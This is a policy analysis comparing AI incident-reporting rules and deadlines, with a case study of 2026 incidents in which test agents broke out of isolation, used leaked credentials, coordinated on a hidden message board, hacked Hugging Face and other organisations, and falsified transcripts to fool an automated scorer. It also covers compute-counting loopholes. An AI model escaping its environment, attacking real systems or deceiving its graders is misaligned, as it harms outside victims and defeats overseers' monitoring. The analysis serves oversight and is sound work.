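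Commitment 9 puts the chain of events in the first report, for example that an agent received a request, opened a folder and deleted its contents. The root cause analysis, which explains why the agent deleted them, comes later. This order is sensible because a company can usually reconstruct the sequence from its logs before it understands the reasons. Sidhu and colleagues also separate the two. They ask reporters to describe observable behaviour and "avoid causal explanations" in the form's description field, and to put suspected causes in a different field.

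Most formats record the type of harm and some measure of its size. CSET's proposal adds how often the harm occurs, whether it can be reversed, and "optionality", which broadly means whether the people affected could have avoided the system. Sidhu and colleagues doubt that a company can always judge reversibility when it first reports, and they would make such questions optional or leave them for a follow-up. They also criticise the Commission's narrow focus on users, since non-users can be harmed too, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car or someone who loses money to a scammer using a cloned voice. Their own template counts users and non-users separately.

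The Commission's format for general-purpose models is the strongest on corrective measures. A developer has to describe its own response and say what it thinks the authorities should do, such as warn hospitals. The OECD has an optional field for prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation, meant for submitters who belong to the organisation that developed or deployed the system. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has a field for safeguards and mitigations relevant to an incident, but none for action taken afterwards. An authority that used the template would have to add that field to tell whether the danger was continuing.

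### Deadlines

| Scheme | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
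| | Death | 10 days |
| | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The figures for the Code come from act legal. The figures for California, and most of those for Article 73, come from Sidhu and colleagues. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the 72-hour limit when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

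The EU's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. A developer has five days to report stolen weights and ten to report a death. A plausible reason is that officials can still do something about stolen weights or a power grid that is down, but they cannot reverse a death. These deadlines are outer limits, because Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay."

California's deadline depends on whether people are still in danger, which is a better guide to urgency. If they are, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report goes to Cal OES. A case where a model is helping someone prepare an attack would require the 24-hour notice if it met the definition of a critical safety incident. The Code has no equivalent rule for imminent danger.

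The two states also count their deadlines from different events. California counts from the developer's discovery of the incident. New York's limit, as Hochul announced it, runs from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred. A company could spend weeks deciding whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and still meet New York's 72-hour limit, so New York's shorter limit could produce a later report than California's. An authority can detect this only if the form records both when the company first saw the evidence and when it reached its conclusion.

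### Reporting in stages

Short deadlines work only if a developer may submit an incomplete report. Under the Code, a developer puts items 1 to 7 in its initial report and notes what it does not yet know. It then sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days of the resolution. Article 73 also permits an incomplete first report followed by a complete one, but sets no timetable. In California, a developer may amend its report when it learns more but does not have to.

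Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that someone copied a model's weights in February. Under the Code, the initial report is due by 6 March and might contain little more than the model's name, the suspected date of the theft and a note that the developer has closed the account the thief used. If the developer files on 6 March, an update is due on 3 April. If the incident is resolved on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

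In this example, the word "resolved" is ambiguous. The company can shut the thief out and repair the weakness, but it can't make the thief give back the copy. The final report is due in June if "resolved" means that the company's systems are secure again, but it may never be due if the word means that the danger has passed. Monthly updates would continue, but the root cause analysis could be delayed indefinitely. A fixed deadline for that analysis, perhaps six months after discovery, would prevent this.

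Staged reporting can also inflate incident counts. The theft above generates three reports, which could be mistakenly counted as three incidents. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the authority assign a number to the first report, that later reports repeat this number, and that each report be marked as initial, follow-up or final. act legal remarks that one would expect the Commission's template to contain a clear field for this status, which implies that the template lacks one, although it is designed for staged reporting and the field would be easy to add.

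It is harder to decide how much explanation to require at the start. CSET and the OECD have detailed causal categories from the outset, while the Commission begins with a few open questions. An early explanation can help other companies look for the same fault, but it can also be wrong, and a company may be slow to withdraw an explanation it has put in writing. Sidhu and colleagues call the early answer a "suspected" cause, which shares the explanation without presenting it as a finding.

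### Known, estimated or unknown

Sidhu and colleagues base their template on five principles:

- **Iterative.** Reports come in linked stages, with an automatic timestamp on each.
- **Pragmatic.** The first report covers only what a company can reasonably provide, such as the system's identity, the main types of harm, rough quantities and suspected causes.
- **Epistemically transparent.** Reporters mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown.
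- **Unambiguous.** Questions are precise and list factors to consider. "Likely causality" on its own is too vague.
- **Analysable.** Authorities can export the reports in a machine-readable form and sort them again later under more detailed categories.

The most useful of these ideas is marking each answer as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". If a company leaves "number of users affected" empty, a reader can't tell whether nobody was affected, nobody counted or somebody skipped the question. If it enters 4,000, that might be an exact count from the logs or a guess based on 12 complaints. When the figure is marked "estimated", an analyst knows not to add it to exact counts from other companies. Readers can also see an investigation's progress across successive reports as answers change from "unknown" to "known".

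Only six of the template's fields have the three boxes, fewer than the principle suggests: the start, detection and end dates, the numbers of users and non-users affected, and the economic damage. The list of suspected causes includes "unknown", but a reporter who ticks "model issue" cannot show whether engineers reproduced the fault or merely suspect it, even though causes are the most uncertain part of a report. The AI Incident Database's Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy already marks each label as "known" or "potential", and the template could do the same.

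"Estimated" is also too broad a label. An estimate of 4,000 might mean between 3,900 and 4,100, or between 500 and 30,000. Asking for a lower and an upper figure, with a line on how the company arrived at them, would add little work. Lawyers may prefer "unknown" wherever an estimate could embarrass the company. That answer is reasonable on the second day, but a final report should explain why nobody could find out.

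Sidhu and colleagues offer the template as a starting point and do not report testing it on real incidents. A fairly easy test would be to give several people the same case file and compare their completed forms.

### What agents add

An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, browsing websites or sending messages, often without a human approving each step. When a chatbot gives harmful advice, the conversation usually contains most of the evidence. But an agent might take several hundred actions before anything visibly goes wrong, and the action that caused the problem may come early.

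Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell and colleagues (2025) that sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include the training data and the way the model learned. Contextual factors include the tools the agent could reach and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. Cognitive errors include misinterpreting a request. The framework also specifies the activity logs and system information an investigator needs to decide which factors apply.

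Those records matter because different causes can produce the same visible result. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger, it may have obeyed an instruction hidden in an email, misread what its user wanted, or followed a habit learned in training. The remedy depends on the cause, since a company might filter incoming email in the first case but might need to retrain the model in the last. Press reports seldom contain enough detail to identify the cause.

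A report on an agent therefore needs fields that an ordinary form lacks. It should record what the agent did, in order, including every tool call. It should also list the accounts and credentials the agent used and its permissions at the time, which may have been broader than the task required. It should identify other systems involved, since one agent may act on another's mistaken message. The OECD has optional fields for autonomy and for interaction between AI systems. Sidhu and colleagues go somewhat further by letting the reporter fill in the whole system block once for each system, with space for tools and interactions. But their list of intended uses, which runs from facial recognition to content generation, has no option for agents that write code or operate a computer, so many of the most relevant cases would end up under "other".

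The most detailed proposal for agents comes from industry. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, put forward a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced the draft, opened it to public comment, and listed Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors.

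Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three events that members would report: an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so an agent that broke into a real network while believing it was in a simulation would still have caused a reportable incident. This rule is sound because the agent's belief helps explain the event, and investigators can learn from it only if somebody reports what happened.

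Under SAFE, a member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. The four-business-day limit is shorter than most of the legal deadlines, and the duty to warn affected organisations fills a gap in the state laws, under which developers report to government offices.

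Members would also preserve evidence: prompts, the trace of the agent's actions, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. Preserving this material is separate from including it in the report. Commitment 9 likewise has a developer describe the available evidence to the AI Office and keep its documentation for at least five years. Under either arrangement, investigators can request the full log later if the summary leaves something unexplained. The log has to exist for this to work, so companies must set up logging before an incident. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems agents use today may not be good enough for tracing an incident. Still, large-scale logging looks feasible. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Uber runs a tool that reconstructs the full causal chain of an agent's actions across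 more than 200,000 sessions a day.

An Nvidia executive told Axios that the programme follows NASA's aviation reporting system, and he compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. NASA's system collects written accounts from pilots and other staff, while flight recorders mainly serve official accident investigators. SAFE would need both staff accounts and logs, because a log records what the agent did but not why an engineer gave it those permissions. The draft seems to allow for this, since its reviews would cover human operations and monitoring as well as models and tools.

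SAFE was still a proposal in August 2026, and it would bind only those who join. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both just disclosed the kind of incident SAFE is meant to capture. SAFE was therefore missing the companies whose reports would be most valuable.

### Fixed categories and free text

Any of these fields can be a list of boxes to tick or a blank space to write in. Perset and colleagues favour boxes where possible because they think set answers make reports consistent and easier to compare. The clearest advantage of boxes is that they make reports easy to count. An authority with 2,000 reports can find every case of financial harm to businesses in seconds, if each reporter ticked the right boxes.

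Checkboxes can also remind reporters of causes they might otherwise leave out. A reporter who sees "organisational context" on a list of possible causes may remember that the company had skipped a review, while one given a blank space is more likely to write only about a software fault. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open questions without guidance will produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

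But a list of categories leaves out whatever its designers didn't foresee. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in categories from before the transformer, the design behind current language models. Some lists also combine things that should be separate, such as overreliance and intentional misuse in the OECD's options for how an AI system relates to an incident. A doctor who trusts a diagnostic tool too much and a criminal who exploits one therefore fall into the same category. The reporter can explain the difference in text, but a count of incidents by category wouldn't show it.

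Causes are especially hard to report consistently because the developer has an interest in which cause is recorded. Suppose a customer gives an agent access to all of the customer's files and the agent deletes the wrong ones. One developer might tick "user behaviour" because the customer granted too much access, while another might tick "model issue" because the agent misunderstood a clear request. Both answers are defensible, so an official would need a description of what happened to classify the two cases the same way.

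A sensible form uses boxes for facts that two honest people would record alike, such as dates, versions, countries and types of harm, and free text for the chain of events. Causes need both, with the free text first so that the list of options doesn't influence the reporter's account. Free text takes more work to analyse, though language models may reduce that work. Sidhu and colleagues cite work by Mylius that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. An authority that keeps the original descriptions can also re-sort them whenever its categories improve, which it can't do with ticked boxes alone.

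## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were reported

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that they were its own. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three other organisations, the first in April. A California official has said that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. But the companies published far more than the four items on California's form, so the legal definitions, deadlines and fields can be tested on real events.

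### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they reached the internet through software flaws, used leaked credentials and coordinated on an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

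Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

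On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. Willison (2026) highlights this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

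Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They rebuilt the service, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

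OpenAI took 23 days from the June alert to connect its agents to an attack on another company. The earlier events had no outside victim that OpenAI knew of, so it would probably have classed them as near misses, which neither California nor the EU generally requires companies to report. These events are a good reason to include "an agent escapes its test environment" in a short list of reportable near misses. A legal duty to report might not have been enough, though, because the staff who saw the June activity misjudged it, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the agents' communication mattered.

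OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, took no payment for the assessment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

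The limits on their scope matter more. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its repairs were out of scope. A regulator would first want to know when the company learned of the problem and what it did next. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for both.

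### Anthropic's review

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and within a day Anthropic had identified three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, although it had reached only two of the three, and published its account on 30 July.

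The cause at Anthropic was different from the cause at OpenAI. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. The models therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise, at least at first. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while an internal test model stopped once it recognised this.

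This is the clearest example so far of one company's report helping another find harm. Anthropic identified the incidents three days after OpenAI's announcement, and neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic learned of the attack from a public blog post, not from an authority. The post was enough in this case because OpenAI had described the type of failure and the kind of test involved.

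Anthropic's total of three incidents depends on what it chose to count. Six test runs caused the incidents, and four of those runs hit the same organisation and reached several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. Anthropic counts one victim in that case, a security company whose credentials the model stole, and leaves out the owners of the other 14 systems. An incident reporting form should therefore have separate fields for the number of runs, systems and organisations.

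### Dates and delays

OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Meta and Google also made disclosures. Meta had made its disclosure by 24 August, when Constantin (2026) mentioned it in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim or authority | Publication | First to disclose |
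|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July; Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July; full reports 26 August | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | Earliest in April; others unknown | 24 July | 27 July, with one victim not yet reached; authority unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
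| OpenAI agents, Medicare portal | June | By August | Australian government, 10 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 24 August | Unknown |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first three rows allow a rough calculation of the delays. Where only the month is known, the delay is given as a range from the shortest possible interval to the longest. The Medicare column assumes that OpenAI first learned of the access in August.

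| Interval | Hugging Face | Anthropic, April | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the event to the developer's discovery | 11 days | 85–114 days | 32–91 days |
| Discovery to notice | Same day | 3 days | 10–40 days |
| Discovery to the developer's first publication | 1 day | 6 days | Unknown |

In the first two cases, nearly all the delay came before the developer knew what had happened. Reporting deadlines start at discovery or later, so they don't shorten that period. Anthropic would have easily met a 15-day limit, even though the intrusion it reported was about three months old. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay far more than a stricter deadline would have.

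The Medicare case is different because OpenAI may have held the information for weeks. If a 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have met it only if it learned of the access on or after 26 August.

### A report on the Hugging Face case

Nobody has published a completed legal form for the attack. The table fills in the main fields from the public accounts.

| Field | Answer in the public accounts | Disagreement or gap |
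|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 July, 02:28 UTC, according to Hugging Face | OpenAI dates the internet access to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July |
| End | 13 July, 14:14 UTC, according to Hugging Face | OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and shut down a last version of the model family on 29 July |
| Detection | Hugging Face: the week of 13 July; OpenAI: 19 July | OpenAI had related alerts on 27 June and 5 July |
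| Models | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | The internal model has no public name or version number |
| Harm | Stolen credentials, source code and some private data | The first disclosures by both companies give no financial loss |
| Who was harmed | Hugging Face and holders of accounts on other services | On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking for harm to customers and partners; OpenAI withholds the name of one service |
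| Cause | Agents trying to cheat on a test | The accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face |
| Corrective measures | OpenAI blocked the test and restricted the model; Hugging Face fixed the flaws and replaced credentials | The outside reviewers did not assess OpenAI's repairs |
| Related near misses | Events in May, June and early July | OpenAI's first disclosure omits them |

The times from Hugging Face come from a later reconstruction quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It covers the approximately 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

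The incident could reasonably be given several start dates, depending on how events are grouped. On 26 May, during unrelated work, agents used other people's Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July attack and treats it as separate. It also treats the agents' later takeover of a research cluster inside OpenAI as separate. But it says that the internal model behind most of the attack was trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. An authority that grouped events by root cause might well combine all of this into one incident lasting about two months, while one that grouped them by victim would record at least two shorter incidents.

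OpenAI's description of the models involved became more detailed over time. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it added that the second model was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. The outside reviewers call this prototype "HPIM", while OpenAI calls it "IM1", so someone building a database from the two reports could easily record it as two models. A shared identifier, even a meaningless code, would prevent this without revealing anything about the model.

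OpenAI posted its corrections as dated updates above the original text, so readers can see what changed and when. The original disclosure would have been incomplete under the EU's Code of Practice because it gave no dates for the attack. It did describe the harm, the chain of events and the response.

The reports disagree about the cause of the incident. OpenAI's first disclosure described agents breaking in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still lists looking up solutions as a primary driver, but it also describes the worry about the scorer. The cause affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better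 might stop an agent that is looking for them but would do little about one that wants to fool the scorer.

Investigators could establish this only because OpenAI had kept the agents' reasoning and messages. Even these records were imperfect, because Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification by agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. A report on an agent incident should therefore state which logs the investigators compared and whether the agents could have altered them.

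Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what reports on attacks against AI agents should contain. The fields they propose include communication between agents, delegation from one agent to another, and what an agent reads from and writes to its memory. They suggest that the same fields could describe attacks by agents, and they cite the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The Hugging Face attack shows why the communication field is useful, since a form with space for only one agent's actions would have left no room to record how hundreds of agents pooled their work. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for a compromise that develops slowly. Anthropic found its April incidents within that period, but not by a wide margin.

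### Whether the law required a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. His remark is the closest California has come to a ruling. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considered the laws of California, New York and Illinois and found it "far from clear" whether the hack had to be reported.

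Three of the four parts of California's definition plainly don't fit the incidents. Nobody is known to have died or suffered bodily injury, and no account suggests damage near $1 billion. The remaining part covers deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and materially raises catastrophic risk.

The evidence of falsified transcripts matters here because ExploitGym tests hacking ability, so the exemption for evaluations designed to provoke deception probably does not apply. However, in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the deception was aimed at the automated scorer, not people. Developers use these scores to decide what safeguards a model needs, which weakens the argument OpenAI could make that a scorer only grades a task and is not one of its controls. Snow spoke 16 days before the outside reviewers published their findings, so his statement is good evidence of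 how Cal OES saw the case in early August but doesn't settle whether the deception was reportable.

Whether the incident was reportable under the EU AI Act depends partly on which model was responsible. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's internal prototype, which drove most of the attack, may fall under that exclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available, though not in the configuration OpenAI was testing. The agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset, but it is doubtful that this amounts to serious harm to property.

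The AI Office's broader reading could cover the damage inside OpenAI, because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches of a model's own infrastructure. Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July. If that was reportable and OpenAI understood it by 20 July, the initial report was due within five days, by 25 July. Oddly, under this reading a break-in at the developer could be reportable by itself, but a break-in by the developer's model at another company would be reportable only if it caused one of the four listed harms.

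Anthropic's incidents look even less likely to have met California's definition. They caused no known injuries, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt by its models to escape the test environment. In the EU, the stolen credentials and data might count as serious property harm, or as an infringement of fundamental rights if the database held personal information. Neither point is clear from Anthropic's account. The Medicare access would have met California's definition only if it involved injury, catastrophic damage or deception of the developer. Whether it met the EU's definition would depend on what the agents reached and whether EU law protected it. Too little is known about the Meta and Google events to classify them.

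### What followed

Neither OpenAI's first disclosure nor Anthropic's mentions a report to the AI Office or Cal OES, though the companies may have filed one. The text of SB 53 on CounselStack exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so the public might not learn of a voluntary report to Cal OES. If Cal OES keeps to Snow's view, the attack may be missing from its first annual summary of critical safety incidents.

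California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Besides SB 53, Bonta has leverage from a binding agreement, including security commitments, that OpenAI signed when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025.

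OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would address the long delays before incidents were discovered, but the quoted wording doesn't mention reporting. Unless legislators also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could find such conduct and have no duty to tell the state. The draft SAFE rules have a simpler trigger, unauthorised access to someone else's system, which would cover the Hugging Face attack and all three of Anthropic's incidents.

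Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. On 4 September, he and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to agree on a common pace of development, with outside verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them as saying that they did not see the pact as a replacement for government action.

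The most specific change to reporting is at OpenAI, which is writing rules on which model behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both had occurred by late May. The rules will also specify who can stop a test. In June, the staff on call advised that the run could continue, although responders had already found that agents were using an improvised message board.

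## Which computation counts as training compute

A model's training compute figure depends on which computation is counted. Companies do a lot of computation for a frontier model that never adjusts the model's own weights. They generate training data, train versions that they later abandon, and train other models that are used to train it. Depending on how much of this a counting rule includes, the same model's total can be just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or more than three times that threshold.

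### The stages that use compute

- Pre-training is the long first run, in which the model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data.
- In synthetic data generation, a company runs an existing model to write training examples, and often keeps only the best of them.
- Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of examples, such as worked maths problems or refusals of criminal requests.
- Reinforcement learning uses compute both for the model's attempts at tasks and for the adjustments to its weights. Some developers also train a separate "reward model" to score the attempts.
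- Discarded runs include failed experiments and branches, which are alternative versions of a model that the company trains and then drops.
- Evaluation means running a model to measure what it can do or how safely it behaves.
- In distillation, a company trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Someone has to train the teacher first, often with far more compute than the student needs.

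### Four counting rules

The EU AI Act applies its threshold to "cumulative" compute. According to the Act's recitals, this covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and must always include compute that directly updates its weights. An annex lists what they may leave out. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

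The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out the industry's preferred method in seven principles. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the widest count, which includes all compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, except for open resources and work done only to reduce risks to society.

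In the table, "no rule" means that the text doesn't mention the item.

| Item | EU guidelines, Annex A.1 | Forum's brief | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including rejected samples | No rule | No rule | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | No rule | No rule | Does not count if free and already open; the developer's own recent releases may count |
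| Fine-tuning | Counts | No separate rule; presumably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning for safety only | Counts | No rule | Counts, as fine-tuning | Does not count |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named; counts under the general rule | No separate rule; presumably counts | Counts | Not named; counts under the general rule |
| Training a reward model | Does not count | No rule | No rule | Counts under the general rule |
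| Discarded runs | Do not count if they only taught staff something | Do not count | No rule | Count |
| Evaluation | Does not count if purely diagnostic | No rule | No rule | Counts, unless done only to reduce risks to society |
| Training a teacher model | **Does not count** | No rule | No rule | **Counts**, unless the teacher was already open |
| Merged or reused weights | Count | Count if the company trains the combined model further | The original run counts | Count, unless already open |
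| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Does not count | No rule | Counts |

The European annex should explicitly mention reinforcement learning. The compute used to update the weights clearly counts as training compute. The model's attempts at tasks can also take up much of the compute, and the general rule should cover them because they contribute to the model's capabilities. But a developer that wanted to report a lower figure might argue that the attempts don't count because they don't themselves change any weights.

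The last row covers a technique in which the hardware discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which uses less memory but more arithmetic. The Forum and the Commission exclude the repeated work because it doesn't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues include it because the hardware performs it, and they worry that every exclusion gives developers another way to lower the count.

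The European rules have probably not changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The July date is exactly a year after the original, so it may be a mistake. Mayer Brown gives the same compute criterion for a general-purpose model as the original text (10^23 FLOP) and mentions no new counting rule. The AI Office has also released answers to frequently asked questions about how the thresholds relate to systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

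The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines at any time, and it says the list of exclusions may change with the technology. Enforcement has begun, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

### One model, four totals

Suppose a company plans to sell a model in Europe. The company trained both the model and the teacher model that generated the synthetic data used to train it. It has published neither the teacher model nor the data.

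| Stage | FLOP | EU guidelines | Forum's brief | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6×10^24 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | 1.5×10^24 | Counts | No rule | No rule | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2×10^24 | Counts | Presumably counts | Counts | Counts |
| Discarded branches | 5×10^24 | Do not count | Do not count | No rule | Count |
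| Training the teacher | 2×10^25 | Does not count | No rule | No rule | Counts |
| **Total** | | **9.5×10^24** | **8×10^24** | **8×10^24** | **3.45×10^25** |

The Forum and SB 53 totals leave out the items for which those texts have no rule.

Under the Commission's rule, the total is 9.5×10^24, which is 5% below the threshold. Including the discarded branches and the teacher raises it to 3.45×10^25, more than half of which comes from the teacher. Either addition alone would put the model over the threshold.

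The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts and, if the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life. For a company this close to the threshold, another 5×10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would be enough to reach it. That gap is also smaller than the estimation error the guidelines allow.

None of these totals comes near California's threshold of 10^26. If every stage were ten times larger, the stages that SB 53 names would total 8×10^25, and adding the synthetic data would bring the figure to 9.5×10^25, still below the threshold. Adding the discarded branches would bring it to 1.45×10^26. Whether the law covered the company would then depend on whether discarded branches count, which the act doesn't address, so the company would decide for itself.

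### The dispute over distillation

Teacher models matter most in this argument because training them can take more compute than everything else in the count. Casper and colleagues report that the Commission's earlier draft counted this compute. The final guidelines exclude it, and the annex gives no reason. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes the list of exclusions among the changes.

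The exclusion covers only the teacher's training. If a teacher generates data that the company keeps private, the compute used to generate it still counts. In the example, the company therefore includes the 1.5×10^24 FLOP used to generate the data but excludes the 2×10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher.

Casper and colleagues regard distillation as the most important loophole in compute accounting. A company that wants to avoid the duties attached to a threshold can use most of its compute to train a teacher model, then train a student model on the teacher's outputs with less compute and report only the student's compute. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for a training budget of about $6 million. Its developer made it partly by distilling another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, and the budget excludes the cost of training R1.

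Distillation can save a great deal of compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites experiments in which the best distilled models performed as well as ordinary ones with 60% less compute. It also describes a small model that researchers distilled from Meta's LLaMA2-7B using 50 times less compute.

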